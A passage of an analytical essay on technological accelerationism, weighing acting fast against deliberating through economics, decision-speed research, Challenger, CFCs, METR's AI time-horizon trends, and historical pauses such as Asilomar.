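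In this example, the burned investor's problem is that she reflects badly, and thinking more carefully about the loss would fix it. Twain used his cat to make the same point, that we should take from an experience only the wisdom that is in it.

Partners at Andreessen's own firm seem to introspect with their colleagues' help. He says he and Ben Horowitz routinely remind their partners when an emotional reaction to a deal comes from something that went wrong three, six or ten years ago. To act on that reminder, a partner has to notice the feeling, trace it to the past event and decide how much it should count. Given Nisbett and Wilson's findings, this probably works better than introspecting alone, because a colleague may see a cause that the partner would deny.

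Investors can also look back at the companies they turned down. Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful companies it declined to back, including Apple and Google. Such a list restores some of the feedback that the hot-stove effect takes away, but if it leaves out the rejected companies that failed, every refusal will look like a mistake. Andreessen told Stebbings that his firm had been wrong each time it passed on a promising company over its price. He may be right, if he is also counting the promising companies that later failed.

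He also made an exception for bond and lending businesses, where he said "you can't lose money or the whole thing doesn't work" and "you better learn from your mistakes". A lender who charges 5 per cent interest needs 20 good loans to make up for one of the same size on which the borrower repays nothing. If she is too cautious about some group of borrowers, she gives up 5 per cent on each loan she refuses, but if she is not cautious enough, she can lose everything she lent.

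This exception covers many people besides bankers. Andreessen can forget a failed company because he has invested in hundreds of others. The company's founder had only one, and she may have put her savings and ten years of her life into it. She cannot rely on averages as he does, so his attitude to loss suits her much less well. It suits people least when they face a choice they cannot undo.

### Introspection and accountability

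Some critics object to "zero" introspection on moral grounds. Futrelle calls it a "permission slip for zero accountability". He points out that Andreessen's firm invests in companies that make military drones and targeting software, including Anduril and Shield AI, and argues that a man with such investments has reasons not to examine his conscience. He quotes Shield AI's chief executive, Gary Steele, as saying, "We literally spend no time talking about the politics of particular missions." Michaelson's objection is milder. He thinks mature adults should review their choices to do better, and suggests that technology investors might start with the loss of privacy and the spread of hateful material online.

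Futrelle supports his argument with neuroscience, saying that people use the same parts of the brain to understand themselves and others, so a person who stops introspecting will understand other people less well. The brain regions do overlap, but it doesn't follow that neglecting one use damages the other. Many kind and perceptive people seldom think about themselves.

A defender of Andreessen could reply that introspection and accountability are different. Other people can hold a company to account through courts, contracts, elections and newspapers, whether or not its owner is introspective. An investor in weapons might also examine his conscience at length and find it clear, because he sincerely believes that his country needs them. Michaelson himself observes that *Mein Kampf* is full of introspection. Guilt also often doesn't help the people one has harmed, who would usually rather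 have compensation.

Andreessen does not reject responsibility altogether. He told Stebbings that he tries to follow the former Navy SEAL commander Jocko Willink, who advises people to "assume everything is your own fault". Andreessen says this removes his resentment and gives him something to improve. He wanted to send Willink's book to all the founders his firm had backed, but Horowitz stopped him, arguing that founders already blame themselves too much. Andreessen also accepts that some guilt may help correct bad behaviour, though he thinks modern Western culture has taken it much too far.

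The advice to take the blame for everything is hard to reconcile with "zero" introspection, because following it requires a person to look back at his own conduct. The advice is also narrower than it sounds. Andreessen's examples are an investor who did not give him money and a founder who did not accept his money, and in both he is the one who lost something. A person could follow this advice every day and never ask whether he had harmed somebody outside the deal.

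The reply that other people will hold Andreessen to account would be stronger if he welcomed that. In the manifesto he attacked the regulators and risk managers who might check a technology before its release. When he told Senra about critics who say investors fund the wrong things, he answered that nobody had licensed him and he had not applied for a permit. People can reasonably worry less about a powerful man's conscience if somebody else can stop him. Courts, customers and his firm's investors can still penalise him, but mostly after the harm has happened.

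## When is it better to act first than to deliberate?

Courts and customers can punish a mistake afterwards, and for many mistakes that is enough. A café that sells bad coffee loses customers, so no committee has to approve the recipe first. Accelerationists think that most new technology works like this, so people should try things, see what goes wrong and fix it. The economics of knowledge and some of the history of the computer industry provide good arguments for this view. Both arguments depend on people noticing a mistake in time and being able to correct it.

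### What planners cannot know

Andreessen takes his case for markets from Friedrich Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge that no one person has in full. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such knowledge quickly goes out of date, and most of it is lost when officials combine it into statistics. A central board that collected it all before deciding would decide too late and too crudely, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

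That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he learns it from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin or switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know why it became scarce.

Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine" and claims that the centre of a planned economy "knows nothing". Hayek was more careful, granting that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he thought this was only a small part of the knowledge an economy needs. Whether a drug damages the liver is a scientific question, and a pharmacist cannot answer it by looking at the price. Hayek described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons" and did not oppose planning itself. His argument is about who should deliberate,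 and it gives those people no reason to deliberate less.

Hayek approvingly quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who said that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. Hayek had in mind habits and institutions that had already proved successful, so the passage doesn't favour acting without thought in general, though it may seem to. A pilot can follow a checklist without working out the reason for each item because other people worked it out earlier, often after a crash, whereas an untested technology has no such history.

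Prices also leave out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, accuse effective accelerationists of "blind faith in markets" and of wanting to manage a twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century system. Unpriced harm is a better objection to that system than its age, since courts are older still. Hayek himself accepted this objection in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he said governments could ban poisonous substances and noted that a factory owner does not bear all the harm from his smoke.

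### Learning by doing

By acting, people also learn things they could not have worked out beforehand. In his classic 1962 economics paper on learning by doing, Kenneth Arrow cited a Swedish ironworks where output per hour rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years without new investment. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by nearly 90 per cent.

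The economist Quiggin (2023) considers solar power the biggest single example in favour of techno-optimism and criticises Andreessen for overlooking it. By his figures, the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all its nuclear plants. He credits markets with most of this growth, after generous government support at the start. Andreessen prefers nuclear fission, where learning by doing has worked much less well. Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that French reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them. A manufacturer makes millions of solar panels and can improve the next batch within weeks, but an engineer may wait ten years to see how a new reactor performs.

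Andreessen blames the shortage of nuclear reactors on the Precautionary Principle, which he thinks "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". He is right about the strictest version of the principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against all unproven risks forbids everything. But governments mostly accepted a milder version. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". That rule would hardly have restricted the first people to use fire, because the damage they risked, such as burning down a hut, was local and could be repaired.

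### Moving fast and one-way doors

Mark Zuckerberg gave the technology industry its best-known motto for acting first, "Move fast and break things". In 2012, before Facebook went public, he explained to investors that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. In 2014 he replaced the motto with "Move fast with stable infrastructure", because his engineers had been spending so much time on repairs that the old rule no longer made them faster. He still wanted speed, but he had found that some care beforehand saved time overall.

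The newsletter Investing 101's *It's Time To Build... But Build What?* groups the old motto with "growth at all costs" and complains that e/acc, the latest of these doctrines, offers little help in choosing what to build. A company may need years to discover that it built the wrong thing, whereas it can discover a broken website in a week.

In his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos drew a more useful distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions. He called the irreversible ones one-way doors and wanted managers to make them slowly, with a lot of consultation. He called most decisions two-way doors and wanted capable individuals or small groups to make them quickly. He worried that large companies apply the slow procedure to everything and so stop experimenting. In a footnote he added that companies that apply the quick procedure to everything die before they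 get large, so people seldom hear about them. A year later he suggested making most decisions with about 70 per cent of the information one would like to have.

The hardest part of deciding whether to act first is sometimes judging whether the action can be reversed. Facebook used to let outside apps collect data about their users' friends. This seemed reversible because engineers could switch the feature off, and by 2015 they had, but they could not recall the data that apps had already copied. In 2018 Facebook estimated that the data of up to 87 million people had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

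### How fast companies decide

Deliberation does not always take time away from action. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, found that companies that decided quickly deliberated more than slower ones. In 1984 and 1985, her team interviewed every top manager at eight microcomputer companies and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each, such as whether to develop a new product. Four companies took six weeks to four months to decide, and the other four took six to 18 months.

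The fast companies used at least as much information as the slow ones, and often more, but it was a different kind. At one fast company, which Eisenhardt calls Zap, managers checked orders daily and engineering schedules weekly, so they already understood the business when a big decision came up. At Omicron, a slow company, managers spent about six months preparing a forecast of technical trends.

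Fast teams also compared several options at once. When Zap needed cash, it pursued an alliance with another company, a share sale, bank loans and venture capital at the same time. Its preferred partner walked away, and it quickly made a deal with its second choice. Presidential, a slow company, spent nine months on a single product plan and had no alternative ready when the plan collapsed. The fast chief executives consulted everyone, relied most on one or two experienced advisers, and decided themselves if the team could not agree.

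The slow companies made the snap decisions. At Alpha, the chief executive spent most of a year working alone on one idea, which his team then rejected. Because the annual meeting was less than a month away, he forced through a substitute that nobody had analysed. Managers at Triumph, a fast company, planned for the worst outcome of each major decision, which one of them called "knowing your way out". They made some irreversible decisions reversible before committing to them.

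Eisenhardt also reports that the fast companies did better afterwards. Zap's sales rose by 50 per cent, for example, while slow Neutron went bankrupt. She admits that this evidence is "tenuous". She studied only eight companies, all in one booming industry, and drew her conclusions from the same cases she used to illustrate them. Poor performance may also cause slow decisions, because managers of a company in trouble may quarrel over how to save it. Wally and Baum (1994), in *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making*, found in 151 firms that chief executives with greater cognitive ability decide faster. The fast companies might therefore have done better because abler people ran them.

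Larger studies have mostly confirmed a modest link between speed and success. *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) followed 318 chief executives over four years and found that faster decisions predicted later growth and profit. *Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) combined 127 studies of speed in companies and put the overall effect of decision speed on performance at 0.21. If that is a correlation, speed accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in firms' performance.

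Results vary widely around the average. Judge and Miller (1991) found that companies that considered many options at once decided faster in every setting they studied, but that faster companies performed better only in fast-moving industries. For *The speed trap* (2002), Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning spent 19 months observing an internet start-up that went bankrupt. They concluded that a company's past emphasis on speed can itself create the need for more speed.

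*Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) offers a plausible explanation for these conflicting results. The researchers studied one strategic decision at each of 117 British firms, asking one manager how fast it was and another how well it turned out. Faster decisions turned out better in fast-changing markets with plenty of room to grow, but worse in markets that changed just as quickly and offered little growth. The researchers think that firms in growing markets can correct a bad choice, while a single mistake may ruin a firm in a market with little growth. The ratings are managers' opinions, but the pattern fits Bezos's advice well, since speed helped in fast-changing markets only where firms could probably recover from a mistake.

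### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Arrow, who had explained how much people learn by doing, showed with Anthony Fisher why it can still be better to wait. They considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how valuable it will be if left untouched. Planners who leave it alone this year can still develop it next year, but they can't undo development. The chance to decide later with better information therefore has value, called the option value of waiting, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. A planner who compares only the expected costs and benefits of building now will overlook it.

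Suppose a company can launch a product that has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If a test costing 1 would show for certain whether the product would succeed, the company could test first and launch only after a good result. Testing first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average.

If the company can withdraw the product after a bad launch and lose only 2, launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, and the test is a waste of money.

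| | Launch now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| A bad launch is irreversible and loses 50 | 4 | 8 |
| The company can withdraw a bad launch and loses 2 | 8.8 | 8 |

The two rows have the same probabilities and the same prize, and differ only in the size of the loss. With these odds, the test is worth running if a bad launch would lose more than 10. Tests are rarely perfect, but one that caught only half of the bad products would still raise the value of the irreversible launch from 4 to 5.5.

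Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something. A company that delays the irreversible launch for a year without testing anything will face the same gamble a year later. It is fair to criticise regulators on these grounds when they leave applications unreviewed. This is also why pilots are so useful when a company can learn only by doing. If it releases the product to 1 per cent of customers first, and the harm is proportional to the number of users, a bad result causes a loss of 0.5 instead of 50.

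The company and the public may still want different things. Suppose the irreversible failure would cause losses of 50 in total, of which the company would bear only 10 and strangers the rest. For the company, launching now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, the same as testing. If it would bear any less than 10, or if race dynamics (the pressure on rival developers to cut safety work in order to finish first) increased its losses from delay, it would do better to skip the test. Its managers could make this choice without being reckless, just by counting the company's own gains and losses, as the market rewards them for doing.

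### Fifty clean releases

A company that skips its tests may have an excellent safety record for a long time. If each release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through 50 releases without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Out of 100 such companies, about 61 would have perfect records after 50 releases, and their managers would sincerely believe that their methods were safe.

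The companies might still be losing money on average, even if most of them have seen only profits. If a clean release earns $1 million and one release in a hundred causes a disaster that costs $200 million, the average loss is about $1 million per release.

Fifty clean releases are weak evidence of safety, even for someone who reasons well. Suppose a manager starts out thinking her product is equally likely to be completely safe or to have the 1 per cent risk. After 50 releases without trouble, she should still think there is a 38 per cent chance that it is dangerous. She would need nearly 300 clean releases to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

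Most people do not reason this way. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people either 3 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. Among those told the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 88 per cent of those who had to discover the odds by trying both options. The second group usually tried the options so few times that many of them saw the gamble fail less often than its true odds, or never saw it fail. People in this position carry on too long because they have not yet had a loss, unlike investors subject to the hot-stove effect, who give up too soon because of an early one.

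NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. It had flown 24 successful missions when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, whose remark on the ignorance of experts Andreessen quotes in his manifesto, helped to investigate. He found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The programme ended in 2011 with two shuttles lost in 135 flights. At that rate, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 70 per cent.

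The engineers did better partly because they looked at damage from earlier flights as well as whether the crew came home. On those flights, hot gas had damaged the same kind of rubber seals that later failed on *Challenger*. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so an organisation that studies them can learn about a rare danger before it causes a disaster. But managers have to take the time to do this, and they can use a successful flight as an excuse not to.

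### Collingridge's dilemma

Even careful people cannot test for a harm that nobody has thought of. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

CFCs are a good example. Chemists working for General Motors developed these chemicals around 1928 to replace the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators, and they were very safe by the standards of the day. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. By then manufacturers worldwide were putting them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and scientists expect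 the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

A longer safety review in 1928 would probably not have helped, because nobody would have thought to check the ozone layer. This supports the accelerationists' complaint that deliberation has limits, but not the hope that people can simply fix things later, since the repair will take nearly 80 years from the signing of the treaty.

Collingridge, like Hayek, had little faith in forecasts. He advised people to choose technologies that are cheap to correct, to keep alternatives available, and to look for signs of error. He disliked very large projects that take many years, because their builders discover mistakes only after spending most of the money. An accelerationist could accept nearly all of this and still build quickly. Andreessen's wish for a thousand nuclear reactors is harder to reconcile with it, because reactors are usually large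 projects that take years to build.

### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model both halves of the dilemma mathematically. In their model, a new technology speeds up growth in every industry that adopts it, but it may be dangerous, and nobody knows at first whether it is. If it is dangerous, a disaster will happen at an unpredictable time, and industries that already depend on the technology may be unable to stop using it. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can reasonably be that one will not happen.

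In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows, starting in the industries where it could do least harm. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth calls for slower adoption. It will do more damage if it turns out badly, so there is more reason to learn whether it is harmful first. Companies that do not pay for all the damage will adopt too early. A uniform tax on the technology would help but usually not be enough, because some uses are much riskier than others.

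These results follow from the assumptions, so they are not evidence about any real technology. An accelerationist could reject the assumption that damage grows along with benefits, since better vaccines are not usually more dangerous. She could also argue that people often learn about a technology's risks by using it, so a society that holds back learns less. That is a good argument for letting some industries start early, but a poor one for letting them all start at once, because a society that has adopted the technology everywhere has no unaffected industries to rely on if it causes harm.

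### When inaction is irreversible

Accelerationists also reply that the effects of doing nothing can't always be undone either. A patient who dies waiting for a drug gains nothing from its later approval. If a country builds a coal plant instead of a reactor, the plant's carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. Eisenhardt begins her study with Gavilan Computer, which had $31 million from investors and a technological lead, lost both to delays and indecision, and filed for bankruptcy in 1984.

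The earlier calculation can include the risk that a rival takes the whole market while the company tests its irreversible product. Testing first is still better if that risk is below 44 per cent. Above that, the company should launch at once. Accelerationists are therefore right to demand that cautious people consider the risks of delay, which in some cases will be large enough to justify acting first.

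But a loss that is irreversible for a company may not be irreversible for everyone else. Gavilan never regained its lead, but its customers could buy computers from its competitors. When one firm waits and another goes ahead, society usually still gets the invention, only later. A disaster, however, can permanently harm people who had no part in the decision.

Andreessen's best-known complaint about inaction shows how hard it is to judge the harm it does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he said he wrote his 2020 essay "It's Time to Build" out of frustration with New York, which was so short of protective equipment against COVID-19 that it was asking people to donate rain ponchos to hospitals. By 2023 he believed that gowns and masks had probably made no difference, because the virus travels through the air. He overstates this, since a well-fitted respirator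 filters out most airborne particles. But even if he were right, hospitals would have been wise to stock up in early 2020, because unneeded gowns cost little and it would have been too late to order them once patients arrived.

Delay can also last much longer than anyone intended. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban was still in force in June 2025, when Trump ordered regulators to lift it. By then engineers had found ways to make the sonic boom much quieter, but the ban had given companies little reason to build aircraft that would prove it. A government can avoid some of this by setting an end date for a delay, or by announcing in advance which test results would end it.

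## Can a society still deliberate when technology keeps speeding up?

Setting an end date for a delay helps only if people can learn and decide something before the date arrives. Land thinks they are running out of time to do so. His 2017 essay on accelerationism is largely about this shortage. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Positive feedback between trade and machines makes technology change faster and faster.
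2. The faster things change, the less time people have to decide about them before the situation is different.
3. Parliaments, courts and public debates take as long as they ever did.
4. People overlook the problem because they have always had time to think. They mistake that time for "an historical constant, rather than a variable".
5. By the time they start to debate acceleration, they are too late to control it, and "events increasingly just happen".
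6. "The only way forward is through, which means further in."

Land assumes that institutions cannot speed up and offers little argument for it. His only recommendation is to go "further in". The rest is description, and a reader could accept all of it and draw the opposite conclusion. Land compares the situation to a "brake failure", but a driver whose brakes fail normally tries to slow the car another way, by changing down a gear, pulling the handbrake and looking for an uphill road. Land also does not claim that quick decisions are good ones. He warns readers that if they get the question wrong because they rushed, they may lose very badly.

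Land is right that positive feedback can shrink the time available for thinking, but it does not always do so. Savings at 5 per cent interest grow by positive feedback, because the interest earns interest, yet they double every 14 years however large they get. Time runs out only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit into 70 months. Something would stop the growth before it became infinite, but people would have almost no time to think near the end. Land's conclusion therefore depends on how strong the feedback is.

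### A hundredfold in two years

AI is a good test of this question because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months.

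Over a decision that takes L months, a quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(L/d):

| Length of the decision | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 102 times |

At the faster rate, if models could handle one-hour tasks when a committee opened its hearings, they would handle 100-hour tasks by the final vote two years later. Legislators would have to finish in about a year for task length to grow only elevenfold.

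Technology advanced while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, as Land would expect, but negotiators were still able to change the bill. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Negotiators added such rules before the law came into force in August 2024.

The trend holds up fairly well when researchers check it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Even so, an error of up to 10 per cent in either direction in the 3.6-month doubling time would mean growth over two years of anywhere from 67 to 170 times.

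Difficulty does not rise in proportion to the length of a task, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR found that it was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, and warned that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Judgement is harder to train. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new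 tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year before.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such benchmarks with work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, he finds that extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap alone would give legislators little extra time, because horizons that were 33 times shorter but doubled just as fast would be only about 18 months behind. Naam's more important claim is that, between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. This comparison covers only four months at one company, but if the difference lasts, the hundredfold figure will greatly exaggerate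 what happens in offices.

None of these figures measures social change. Parliaments mostly respond to lost jobs, accidents and prices, which depend on how quickly people adopt a technology. American factories took about forty years after the first power stations opened to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. But some harms can happen before a technology is widely adopted, since a single criminal could do serious damage with a model that can break into hospitals' computers.

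Whether the doublings will keep getting shorter is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a separate assessment of Anthropic in which METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks recent evidence strengthens the case for each step, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about how the doublings shorten moves the arrival of fully automated programming from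 2028 to 2050.

### Speed and democracy

The French theorist Paul Virilio had made a military version of Land's argument in *Speed and Politics* (1977). He wrote that in 1962 the superpowers had about fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack, and that Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut America's to thirty seconds. That would be too little time for debate, so leaders would have to rely on automatic systems or on whoever was at the controls.

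Leaders also made time to deliberate during the Cuban missile crisis. Many of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured air strikes. He kept them talking for days and chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to back down. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. The next year the two governments set up a hotline so that they could communicate faster.

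The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa makes an argument about institutions that Land leaves out. In *Social Acceleration* (2005), he distinguishes faster technology from faster social change, in which jobs, habits and knowledge go out of date sooner, and from a faster pace of life. He thinks democratic decisions may take longer than they used to, because citizens share fewer assumptions and each question affects more groups. Parliaments then fall behind the economy, and courts, markets and governments make decisions in their place. Rosa sees this as a threat to people's power to shape their lives together, and he doesn't advocate speeding it up.

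In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the American political theorist William Scheuerman observes that constitutions are traditionally designed for legislatures to make rules for the future, courts to judge the past and the executive to deal with the present. When everything becomes urgent, presidents and ministers gain power at the expense of legislatures and courts. If Scheuerman is right, events do not "just happen", as Land puts it, because somebody still makes the decisions and voters can object to who it is.

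Williams and Srnicek, the left-wing accelerationists, distinguish speed from acceleration. In their 2013 manifesto they call capitalism's current pace a "simple brain-dead onrush" and want an acceleration that people steer, discovering new possibilities as they go. A company that sells a slightly faster phone every year is moving quickly without discovering anything new. The distinction is useful because it makes choosing a direction part of the goal. But steering also takes time, and Williams and Srnicek had little patience with slow procedures. They told the left to stop putting "democracy-as-process" first and said that secrecy and central authority are sometimes appropriate.

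The Chinese jurist Zheng Ge considers this impatience typical of accelerationists. In 凤凰网's *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview on a Chinese news site, he grants that Land and e/acc differ. Land treats people as fuel and openly despises democracy, while e/acc promises that people will benefit and keeps the ballot box, at least in its rhetoric. But Zheng says both treat technology as an autonomous force, politics as a speed bump, and the time that democratic consultation takes as friction to get round. (The Chinese phrase he uses for such consultation also covers the Communist Party's practice of consulting groups that cannot compete with it for power, so he is not necessarily defending elections.)

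Zheng's criticism applies to Land and to Andreessen's complaints about "vetocracy". Consultation takes time, but planners also learn from it. At a hearing, a farmer may tell them that the site floods every spring, which is the sort of local knowledge that Hayek valued. People are also more willing to obey a rule if somebody listened to them first. But an agency that holds a fourth hearing on the same question probably learns nothing new, so it is fair to call that hearing "friction".

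Zheng also asks what accelerationists want to speed up. He quotes Dean Ball, who drafted the White House's AI Action Plan and now works for OpenAI. Ball calls freely downloadable models "inherently decelerationist" because they cut the profits that leading laboratories would invest in the next models. Zheng replies that such models speed up the spread of AI through the economy. Both effects can occur together, so a government that wants faster AI still has to decide whether it wants new models developed faster or existing ones adopted faster.

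### Deciding early and deciding faster

Land's essay contains a good reply to his pessimism. He mentions a steam engine's governor as an example of negative feedback, which corrects a change instead of amplifying it. The governor's weights spin with the engine, so they respond to its speed without anyone having to notice a change. A society can likewise keep up with a fast process if its corrections run as fast as the process, and people can design those corrections beforehand at their own pace.

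Stock exchanges decide in advance how to respond to a crash. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. Regulators had already debated the threshold at length, so nobody had to debate it on the day. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, when computers were trading far faster than people could follow, futures on the index stopped falling after an automatic pause of five seconds. A legislature could similarly decide now to require a licence for any AI model that passes a specified test of dangerous ability, though it would still have to foresee the danger and choose a good test.

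Rules of this kind last longer if they describe harms instead of particular products. Britain used to ban recreational drugs mostly by naming chemicals, and chemists got round the bans by altering the molecules. In 2014, European monitors identified 101 new drugs, about two a week. By then, Parliament had allowed ministers to ban a drug for up to a year while experts studied it. In 2016 it banned the supply of nearly all substances that affect the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol and medicines. High-street shops stopped selling the new drugs, but street dealers kept selling them.

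Faster expert bodies also need access to the facts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached the public within weeks, much sooner than a parliamentary inquiry would have. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore must take much of the assessment on trust. The auditors whom companies must hire under the White House Accord will be of limited use to the public if companies can also remove evidence from their reports.

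Emergency powers are faster still, and more dangerous. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree in a crisis. In 1932 he issued some 60 emergency decrees while parliament passed five laws, and in February 1933 Hitler's government used the same power to suspend civil liberties. Later constitutions have tried to limit the danger without losing the speed. In South Africa ministers can act at once under a state of emergency, but it ends after 21 days unless parliament extends it, and any extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of members.

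If no rule is ready, the people developing a technology can agree to pause. Molecular biologists did so in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions based on the risk of each experiment. The American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

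In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter requesting a six-month pause on the most powerful AI models. No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a rival company, xAI, four months later. Berg had asked a fairly small group of academics, many dependent on government grants, to postpone named experiments until a conference. The institute, by contrast, asked competing companies to stop work worth billions of dollars, and nobody could check whether they had. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) covers a later appeal for a pause until superintelligence is proven safe and controllable. This appeal at least included a condition for ending the pause, but it offered no way to enforce the pause.

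By September 2026, the AI laboratories themselves wanted someone to enforce restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it "absurd" to race forward at all costs. Land would say that they had noticed too late. But the history of pauses, trading halts and drug laws suggests, more narrowly, that a society will often be too slow if it starts designing its response during a crisis, and that it can act in seconds if it has prepared.

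### Does believing in inevitability help to make it true?

Preparation is worthwhile only if people think they can change the outcome. In 1995, at the CCRU, Land combined "hyper" and "superstition" into "hyperstition", his word for ideas that help bring about what they describe. He describes it as positive feedback that runs through culture. For example, science fiction about intelligent machines might inspire engineers to build them, and the engineers' success would make the fiction more convincing.

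Sociologists have long studied a simpler version of this. In 1948 Robert Merton described how a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Each customer then has a good reason to withdraw her money, and together the withdrawals ruin the bank. Beliefs about an asteroid, by contrast, don't change what it does.

AI development could work like the bank. Suppose two laboratories would each gain 4 if both paused, while one that paused alone would lose 10, and one that carried on would neither gain nor lose. A laboratory then gains by pausing, on average, only if the chance that its rival will pause too is more than about 71 per cent. If both put that chance at 80 per cent, both pause and are right about each other. If both put it at 60 per cent, neither pauses, and each concludes that its rival was never going to stop. Beliefs would matter much less if a laboratory gained most by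 carrying on while the other paused, because it would carry on whatever it expected its rival to do. The laboratories would then need an agreement with penalties.

Some technological forecasts seem to have helped bring about what they predicted. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers came to treat this as a timetable, and from the 1990s they published joint plans for keeping to it, because a firm that fell behind expected to lose its customers. But belief in a forecast is not always enough to make it come true. In the 1960s many people in aviation thought supersonic travel was the obvious next step, and airlines reserved dozens of Concordes. Only 14 entered commercial service, because the aircraft was noisy and used too much fuel.

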